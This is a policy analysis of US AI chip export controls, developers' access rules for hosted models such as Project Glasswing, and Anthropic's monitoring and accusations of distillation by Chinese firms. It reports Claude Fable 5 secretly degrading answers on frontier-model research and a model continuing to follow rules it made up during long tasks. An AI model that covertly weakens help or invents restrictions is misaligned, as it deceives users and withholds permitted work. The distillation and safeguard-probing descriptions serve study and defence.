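Much of the enforcement falls to exporters, foundries and data-centre operators, who must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. This partly answers the complaint in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip controls provide no way to check how chips are used after a sale. But a shell company can deceive operators, and some operators have a financial reason not to look closely. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers they could be sued for serving Chinese clients.

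An exemption for recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see, is difficult to apply because the same chips can run one of these systems and train a language model on the same day. To tell whether the exemption applies, an operator would have to know what its customer is computing as well as who the customer is.

Officials were also divided over whether to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this showed Commerce had resisted publishing it "to the bitter end". That is his inference, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already accused Commerce of standing in the way. President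 Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Chinese companies kept their access partly because of trade diplomacy, which had little to do with how dangerous the chips were.

### The Remote Access Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export-control law to cover a foreign person's use of a network connection to access an item under American jurisdiction, according to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*. Michael Lawler, a Republican from New York, introduced the bill in April 2025, arguing that controls on physical exports still let China use American technology through the cloud.

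The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026 (The Lobby, *Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate referred the bill to its banking committee and had not passed it when the November rule appeared.

The rule doesn't make the bill redundant. Because the rule works through the transfer and use of chips, Commerce still has to connect a rental to a chip it controls. Under the bill, it could regulate remote access directly, without relying on the kind of argument it used in June 2026 to treat access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. A later administration could also withdraw the rule much more easily than it could get a law repealed. But the bill's definition covers access to any controlled item, so its effect on ordinary cloud computing would depend on the regulations that followed.

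### Permission at a price

A government that can refuse a licence can also set conditions for granting one. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling certain weaker AI chips to China. In December Trump offered a larger deal under which, according to Pillsbury (2026), the government would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in China for a 25% fee.

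The Commerce Department put this into effect on January 15, 2026, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP that also met a limit on memory speed (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Nvidia's H200 qualifies, at about 15,800 TPP, but its newer Blackwell data-centre chips are too powerful.

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to show that American customers have enough supply, and it caps a product's sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. The buyer must check its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and an independent laboratory must test the chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the United States simultaneously introduced a tariff on chips with the same performance thresholds. The tariff offers a way to collect the fee, because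 chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States for testing before they go on to China.

The testing and customer checks address security, and the supply condition protects American buyers, but the fee does neither. A payment to the Treasury doesn't reduce any threat that an H200 in China poses to national security, and if there is no threat, the case for requiring a licence is weak. A defender of the policy could reply that the risk is moderate and that the sale keeps Chinese buyers dependent on an American supplier. On that view, the fee is the price of a concession, and a government that profits from granting access has a reason to keep the restriction that lets it charge.

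Gulf states obtained chips through political agreements negotiated with Washington. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At a conservative 36,000 TPP per chip, each approval came to about 1.26 billion TPP, compared with the Diffusion Rule's default allocation of 790 million for an entire middle-tier country. That rule at least let countries see their limits in a published regulation.

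The administration has also tried to make such exports routine. An executive order in July 2025 created an American AI export programme, in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, models, software and security, and the government helps with financing. A country that accepts a package gains computing power sooner than it could build its own. It also depends on the suppliers for spare parts, upgrades and further chips, and those suppliers must follow American export law.

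### Did the controls slow Chinese developers?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. This is direct testimony that the ban held the company back, and it is more believable because a Chinese developer has little reason to flatter American policy. It doesn't show how much time DeepSeek lost.

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had been allowed to sell to China. Many people took V3's ability to compete with leading American models as proof that the controls had failed. But V3 is evidence of what a skilled team could do with nearly the best hardware of 2023, and not much evidence of what that team could have done without it. The chip shortage may also have pushed DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, and because DeepSeek published its methods, others could learn from them.

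In October 2026, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls had helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, while Chinese rivals found workarounds to narrow the gap. The lead alone doesn't show how much the controls contributed, because American companies also had more money to spend. Chips may still matter despite the narrowing gap, since Chinese companies could rent them abroad throughout this period. If the November rule works, the next year or two should provide a better test, because Chinese developers would fall further behind if computing power is what holds them back.

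The main argument that the controls sped up Chinese chip-making is that they increased demand for domestic chips. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy slower domestic chips with less mature software. When they could no longer count on Nvidia's supply, Huawei and other Chinese designers gained customers who would pay for their products and help find the faults. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years, and called the controls a failure. He had an obvious interest in loosening them, but one would expect the leading supplier to lose customers when a government bars it from selling its best products.

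Supply is the weaker part of the argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The American company xAI had about that many Nvidia chips in a single cluster in Memphis. Kessler was defending his own agency's policy, and Chinese output may have grown a lot since. But China had been subsidising its chip industry since well before 2022, and the controls on manufacturing equipment limited what that money could buy. The ban on chips thus gives Chinese manufacturers a protected market, while the ban on equipment makes it harder for them to supply it.

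Selling H200s to China could take some of that market back for Nvidia, which is roughly what Huang argued for. It would also give Chinese developers more computing power immediately, while any harm to Huawei would take years to appear. The outcome also depends on Beijing, whose regulators in 2025 discouraged large companies from buying the weaker Nvidia chips that Washington had just cleared for sale to them.

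## How companies decide who may use their models

Since 2022 the US government has set increasingly detailed rules on who may buy advanced AI chips, but it has left most decisions about who may use a hosted model to the developers, who decide largely through their terms of service. Customers accept the terms when they open an account, and the developer can close the account of anyone who breaks them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models.

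### Countries and owners

The terms also limit where customers may be. By September 2025, companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A developer can check a customer's billing address and internet connection, but a Chinese group with an office in Singapore can supply a real Singapore address.

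In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 4, 2025), Anthropic barred any organisation whose owners control it from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. A Singapore company owned by a Beijing group therefore loses access, as does the Singapore company's German subsidiary. Anthropic could also exclude a company with a 30% Chinese shareholder if it judged that the shareholder had control, but it didn't explain in the announcement how it would decide this.

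Anthropic's main reason was that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their leaders prefer. It also feared that subsidiaries would use distillation to build their own models and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic is one of the companies they would compete with, so the second reason is commercial as well as strategic.

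An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Anthropic's sales were then running at about $5 billion a year, so the estimated loss was several percent of sales.

The US government had applied a similar ownership test to chips since 2023, but not to the use of hosted models. Anthropic therefore restricted access more than the government required, and in the same announcement it called for strong export controls. Firms can evade both rules through shell companies.

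### Project Glasswing

Country and ownership rules exclude whole classes of customers. In April 2026, Anthropic took the opposite approach with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, by naming the few customers who could use it.

Anthropic said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon, and wanted maintainers of important software to fix its flaws first.

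Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside partners, all American, that would get access to its model Mythos Preview. They were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google; the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and volunteer maintainers of open-source projects could apply through a separate programme. Anthropic promised participants a total of up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It said it didn't plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, and that models of that strength would have to wait for safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

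On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the selection more precisely than the April announcement did. Members had to be organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them such an attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic had consulted existing partners, the security industry and the US government, and the White House later took an interest in who received models early.

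SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. If ENISA joined with the June group, it received access eight weeks after an American bank did.

One of the early objections to this way of choosing came from a competitor. A week after the launch, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said that it wasn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI didn't mention Anthropic, and it had a rival programme to promote, but the point holds for anyone outside the list. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but it had admitted about 200 by then.

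On June 9 Anthropic released the next version in two forms with the same weights. The public form, Fable 5, used classifiers (separate programs that screen requests) to send cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. Glasswing members received Mythos 5, which didn't have those restrictions. In August Anthropic widened access to Mythos 5's security skills through cybersecurity companies and set up a $35 million fund of usage credits, mainly for open-source developers (ThaiCERT, *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, 2026).

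### From invitation to application

In October Anthropic replaced much of this with its *Cyber Verification Program*, which people could apply to join. The program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos models, and Glasswing's members moved to the highest.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Approved users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
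| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on the organisation's own systems, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual qualifies for the lowest tier by showing a government ID and describing the work. The second tier requires evidence of competence, which established firms can provide more easily. A testing company can qualify with a single document, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A small firm without such a document needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent contract, report or client reference. Each requirement is reasonable for a stranger who wants help writing exploits, but together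 they make it hard for a new firm to get the tool it may need to build a reputation.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for the highest tier. A foreign electric company that wants its grid tested with the fullest version of the model may therefore need approval from American officials as well as Anthropic.

#### OpenAI's wider programme

In February, OpenAI introduced identity checks open to anyone doing security work, along with an invitation-only level of access and $10 million in credits. In April, it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios contrasted this with Anthropic's programme, which it said had roughly 40 organisations. OpenAI wanted to use "clear, objective criteria", increasingly applied by software, so that its staff would not choose who got access.

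The contrast was smaller at the highest level of access. OpenAI also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its current model trained to refuse fewer security tasks. The model could look for flaws in compiled software without the source code. OpenAI offered it first to a limited group of vetted companies, organisations and researchers, and also gave it to the American and British government institutes that test AI models. Most of the thousands of users OpenAI approved got ordinary models with fewer refusals.

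Both companies also wanted to see how people used their least restricted models. OpenAI warned of limits for customers whose data it doesn't keep, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* notes that the warning applies especially to customers who reach the models through another company's platform. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data unless they already have an exemption.

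By autumn the two programmes had become similar. The Blue and Red levels of OpenAI's Daybreak resemble Anthropic's lower two tiers. However, Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which OpenAI doesn't allow after a failed identity check. Anthropic's tiers cover only an organisation's own security work by default, but security firms can apply separately to use the models in work for clients, such as testing.

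### Refusing rivals

A developer that wants security firms as customers may not want companies that build competing models. In August 2025 Wired reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Anthropic's coding tools. OpenAI replied that developers routinely test one another's models, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic. Anthropic said it would still allow access for comparisons and safety tests. OpenAI had ample models of its own, so the cut-off can't have hurt it much.

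In June 2026, Anthropic tried a subtler restriction with Fable 5. Its classifiers looked for requests about building frontier language models, such as how to organise the training of a model across thousands of chips. When they found one, Anthropic deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* preserves the original wording of the policy, which named three possible methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before the model received it, adjust the numbers inside the model while it ran ("steering vectors"), or switch on a small set of extra weights trained to change its behaviour.

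Anthropic disclosed the policy in one passage of a 319-page document. It estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was concerned that Claude would speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, but that it was uncertain how severe that risk was.

A researcher who is refused an answer loses a few minutes, because other models are available, but a secretly weakened answer could waste weeks and might persuade the researcher that a sound idea doesn't work. Zhao's article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *被骂翻了！Anthropic认错*, reports a related objection from Will Brown, head of research at the open-source company Prime Intellect. Brown said that developers couldn't tell whether they had broken the rules, and that the policy could also affect outside evaluators who test frontier models for safety. An evaluator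 who unknowingly received degraded answers would publish wrong results.

Other critics attacked Anthropic's motive. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that the company would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and the imbalance of power would grow. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety "has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) notes that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company.

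Anthropic backed down the day after the release, apologising and saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff." According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), its apps now send a flagged request to the weaker Opus model and notify the user, while on the API the request fails by default and the developer is told why. A statement reproduced by Willison (2026) explains that Anthropic had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one to find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be broader, so it catches more innocent requests. This is a real drawback, but the affected users can at least see it and complain.

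Anthropic kept the refusals but stopped hiding them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defended that outcome in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, arguing that a company may legitimately decline to help others build frontier models, even for partly competitive reasons.

In November 2026, users again accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes Anthropic's spokesman Edwin Wee Arbus, who said that the company did not degrade answers about AI research when serving them. He attributed some of the reports to the model continuing to follow rules it had made up during long tasks. But he also said that during training Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills, such as writing kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently.

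Keeping a skill out of a model's weights is a less selective control than a classifier, because Anthropic can switch off a classifier for an approved customer but can't make the same exception for a missing skill. The user also gets no notice, because no request is flagged.

### Scarce capacity

A developer that runs short of chips for its hosted models must decide which customers to serve. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf, which OpenAI was reportedly about to buy, said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before cutting nearly all its direct capacity for several Claude models. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partners, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". The OpenAI deal collapsed, another startup bought Windsurf, and the Claude models returned in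 July. The shortage is unlikely to have ended in six weeks, so the change of owner probably mattered more.

Companies usually ration access in less personal ways, such as usage limits and prices. In August 2025 Anthropic put weekly limits on its subscriptions and expected fewer than 5% of subscribers to reach them. Prices also ration access. Once their credits ran out, Glasswing members were to pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced, two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for Fable 5. The user caps in the upper security tiers ration access too, although their main purpose is probably to limit how many people could misuse that access. An organisation that exceeds its cap loses the special access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

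### Time for defenders or protection for revenue

The case for limited release rests on how long repairs take. An attacker needs only one working flaw, while a defender has to confirm the report, write a fix and get users to install it. If both receive the same model on the same day, the attacker has the advantage. A few weeks' head start gives the defender the advantage instead. It also protects organizations outside Glasswing, because a fix to the Linux kernel reaches their servers too. It does less for a hospital whose weak point is custom software.

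Critics suspect that the same restrictions protect the developer's revenue. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, called the hidden safeguards a market entrenchment tactic, though he accepted the visible ones for cybersecurity and biology as consistent. A similar argument applies to Glasswing, which benefited large customers whether or not Anthropic intended it to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their clouds, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products. For months, their smaller competitors had to work with weaker models. Restricting access to a model also makes it harder for rivals to distill.

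The timing of wider access can't show whether a company restricted a model to give defenders time or to protect its revenue. With either motive, the company would widen access when a competitor released an equally strong model, because attackers and customers could then get similar tools elsewhere.

Applicants whose importance doesn't match their spending power are more revealing. If safety drives the choice, a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of code should get in before a rich company whose software few others depend on. On this test, the record mostly favours Anthropic. It gave away credits, offered maintainers a way to apply, and in June added water and power companies using a criterion based on how many people an attack would harm. By October an individual with an ID could apply for a Mythos model. The ownership rule also turned away paying customers. But the programme began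 with some of the world's largest technology companies, and Anthropic made the estimates of harm itself.

The policy on rival developers looks worse by the same test. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without adequate safeguards, yet the classifiers respond to the topic of a request regardless of how careful the requester is. Anthropic planned vetted access to the restricted cybersecurity and biology skills for people with good reasons to need them. Its safety argument would be much easier to believe if it offered the same to competitors who could show strong safeguards.

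By June, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, but Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching them. That count does not show whether the head start worked, because a flaw is open to attack until it is patched. A better measure would be how many of these flaws maintainers had fixed and users had patched on their systems before attackers had a comparable model. By Anthropic's June forecast, attackers would have one between December 2026 and June 2027.

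The decisive evidence of a company's motives for granting or refusing access is in its own records of who applied, whom it refused and why, and how much each admitted organisation spends on its products. An outside auditor could compare these records without publishing any names.

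## How access is monitored and withdrawn

An eligibility rule can keep people out only if the company can find out who its customers are and what they do after joining. Anthropic has published enough about its checks to show how they apply to a customer from sign-up to a ban.

### From sign-up to ban

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes identity checks for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. The customer must show a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity later. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's threat report for September, lists possible triggers for such a demand, including signs that someone is reselling access or working from China, Russia or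 Iran. Accounts that fail the check lose access.

An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Anthropic's staff can view them through Persona's system, for example to review an appeal, and a valid legal demand can force their disclosure. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps the images, but its guide gives neither the retention period nor a failure rate for the checks. According to Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude*, the company disables the accounts of users it suspects are under 18 before any age check, and restores them if the users pass.

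Identity checks don't reliably establish nationality. A driving licence often doesn't show citizenship, and even a passport doesn't settle a person's status under the deemed-export rule, because the rule exempts foreign citizens with permanent residency in the United States. A corporate customer may also have thousands of employees from dozens of countries. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time when an export order required it in June 2026, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

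Once customers have an account, classifiers screen their prompts and the model's answers. Harmless requests to Fable 5 sometimes set off these classifiers, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

Anthropic has published an error rate for one set of classifiers, which block attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. They stop fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). At a rate of 0.1%, a coding agent that sends 500 harmless requests during a task would still have about a 39% chance of having at least one blocked, if the errors were independent. Since September 24, 2026, Anthropic has also charged for certain blocked requests, so some customers pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

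A single request rarely proves misuse, so the company compares accounts. It looks for shared payment methods, coordinated timing and large numbers of similar prompts. Acting on a whole group can harm innocent people. Anthropic sometimes puts an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, which affects members whose own accounts are in good standing. These members can request a review.

#### Who keeps the records

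A company can compare requests over time more easily if it keeps them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it began storing all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, and longer if a safety investigation or the law required it. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned business customers that this overrode contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to keep nothing. According to Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*, a limited group of approved reviewers could read flagged material but not export it, and the system logged their access. These limits still protect a law firm much less than having no stored copy would.

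OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promised eligible API customers in August that the company would not keep their prompts or answers. It also previewed a system that looks for misuse across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that this system sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Software still has to read the text to produce that signal, so the promise limits storage and human access but not automated inspection. OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero retention after notifying the customer in writing. It then keeps encrypted logs, which its staff may not review unless the law requires it.

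About two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 after businesses objected, as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports. Competition may have led Anthropic to make this change, which customers had failed to secure through their contracts. Anthropic still argued in its September threat report that safe access to advanced biology skills required some data retention.

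#### Bans and appeals

Anthropic may warn customers before banning them. Its grounds for a ban include repeatedly violating its usage policy, breaching its terms and opening an account from an unsupported location. Banned users must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition lists 1.45 million for the second half, with 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. The July 2026 edition lists a six-month total of 11.4 million, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to almost 11% between the two 2026 editions.

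The reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans in the first half of 2026, but this isn't an error rate. Someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so fraud can inflate the total and make wrongful bans look rarer. Some legitimate users probably give up without appealing. Anthropic doesn't break down its total by reason, so it's impossible to calculate how often it bans ordinary customers by mistake.

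### How distillation works

Distillation is a hard test for monitoring because each request can look harmless. A developer sends many prompts to a strong model, the teacher, saves its answers, and uses them to train another model, the student. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. If *x* is the prompt and *y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the tokens of the answer, the student learns by reducing

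L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>),

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after seeing the prompt and the tokens before it. The student's developer never needs the teacher's weights. It also avoids much of the expensive trial and error that produced the teacher's skills. A strong model can help in other ways, such as writing exercises for the student or grading its attempts.

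Answers are most valuable for training a student model when they include the teacher's reasoning. Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic trained one student on full reasoning records from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of them. The student trained on full records scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. This is why Anthropic shows users a summary, although the result also suggests that a student can still learn a good deal from summaries.

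Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) objects to competitors doing this without permission, and argues that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since some safeguards are separate classifiers that distillation doesn't copy. Anthropic's experiments found that a model trained on another model's outputs could gain dangerous biological or cyber skills from exchanges that contained little about those subjects.

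Anthropic also argues that distillation undermines chip controls, because a developer short of chips can benefit from computing power that an American company has already used. If so, some of the Chinese progress that people cite as evidence against the controls came from American models. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in opposing distillation, because it loses business when a cheaper model can do what Claude does.

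### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. That month OpenAI also told members of a House committee that it had seen signs of DeepSeek trying to distill American models, according to Defense One (2026).

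Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | 273 over ten days |
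| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Over 1,500 |

DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. These counts don't show how much any student model improved. Some of the traffic also served ordinary customers, because Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their users' requests to Claude. The report also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax of running a reseller through a shell company.

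Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It also says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders would need the underlying records to check these claims.

#### Washington's response

In April, a House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies responsible for model extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The next day, the White House science office issued a memorandum on model extraction that committed the government to sharing intelligence with American developers, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

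On September 8, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) went further. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's report, but this may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities.

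The advisory's dates also conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Both American models came out after mid-2025, and the original V3 and R1 were public by January of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then the period is wrong. The evidence for large-scale extraction is fairly strong, since two competing American developers have reported it. The claim that extraction is the core of Chinese AI development needs evidence about how the models were trained, which counts of exchanges can't provide.

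The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said distillation was a neutral, common technique, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models.

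Fortune (2026) points out another inconsistency. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries for training. The settlement weakens any general complaint about learning from other people's work without permission. It has less bearing on the alleged use of stolen payment cards and false identities, which would be fraud whether or not distillation is legal.

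The American agencies recommended better detection, more information sharing between companies, and subtle changes to the answers given to suspected distillers. Changing the answers might hurt a distiller more than an open refusal would, but it carries the same risk for wrongly suspected customers as the hidden weakening of answers for which Anthropic had apologised in June.

#### What happened when Anthropic tightened its controls

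Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that distillers are collecting around 90 to 99% less data. The company tightened access to Claude's reasoning, improved its classifiers and set stricter usage limits for accounts that kept attempting distillation. It banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Anthropic says it also gave up significant revenue, on trillions of tokens, because distillers pay for what they use.

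Anthropic can only measure the distillation it detects, and some distillers may have moved elsewhere. Anthropic reported that Zhipu gave up on extracting Fable's cyber skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American developer's leading model, because it considered their safeguards weaker. One company's controls can therefore protect its own model but have much less effect on the total amount of distillation.

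### Checking customers and chips

Cloud providers can check who their customers are and who owns them, but they usually know less than a model developer about what those customers are doing. They can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long without reading the customer's data. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers and report certain large training runs that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power now gives data-centre operators a strong reason to investigate who owns their customers.

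The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would allow advanced chips to be exported only if their location can be verified after sale. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds means that the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. A fast enough reply to a server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was still in the region and not in China. A slow reply does not prove that the chip has moved, because network congestion can also cause delays.

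In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location. Such tools can deter buyers. Chinese regulators had summoned the company that July over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chips, though Nvidia denied that the chips had them. Location checks might reveal that a chip had been smuggled from Malaysia to China, but not that a company in Beijing was remotely using a chip still in Malaysia.

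### What providers learn and pass to states

A model provider can see how customers use its model, which reveals much more than a chip's location. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in drone technology. It also describes a Chinese studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic once searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so the search also gave an American company a view of harmless work by foreign researchers.

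In the strangest cases, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed sensitive information from their users to Anthropic, an American company. One user, whom Anthropic thinks was affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, believing that Moonshot's Kimi was analysing them. DeepSeek's traffic included working passwords for a Russian government database.

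Anthropic writes that providers have "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". This visibility is close to Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, except that the company sees the information first and has some choice about what to pass on. Anthropic chose the published cases because they were notable, and they support its argument for stricter identity checks. The cases aren't a representative sample of how people use Claude, and they provide no evidence about the use of models running on private machines.

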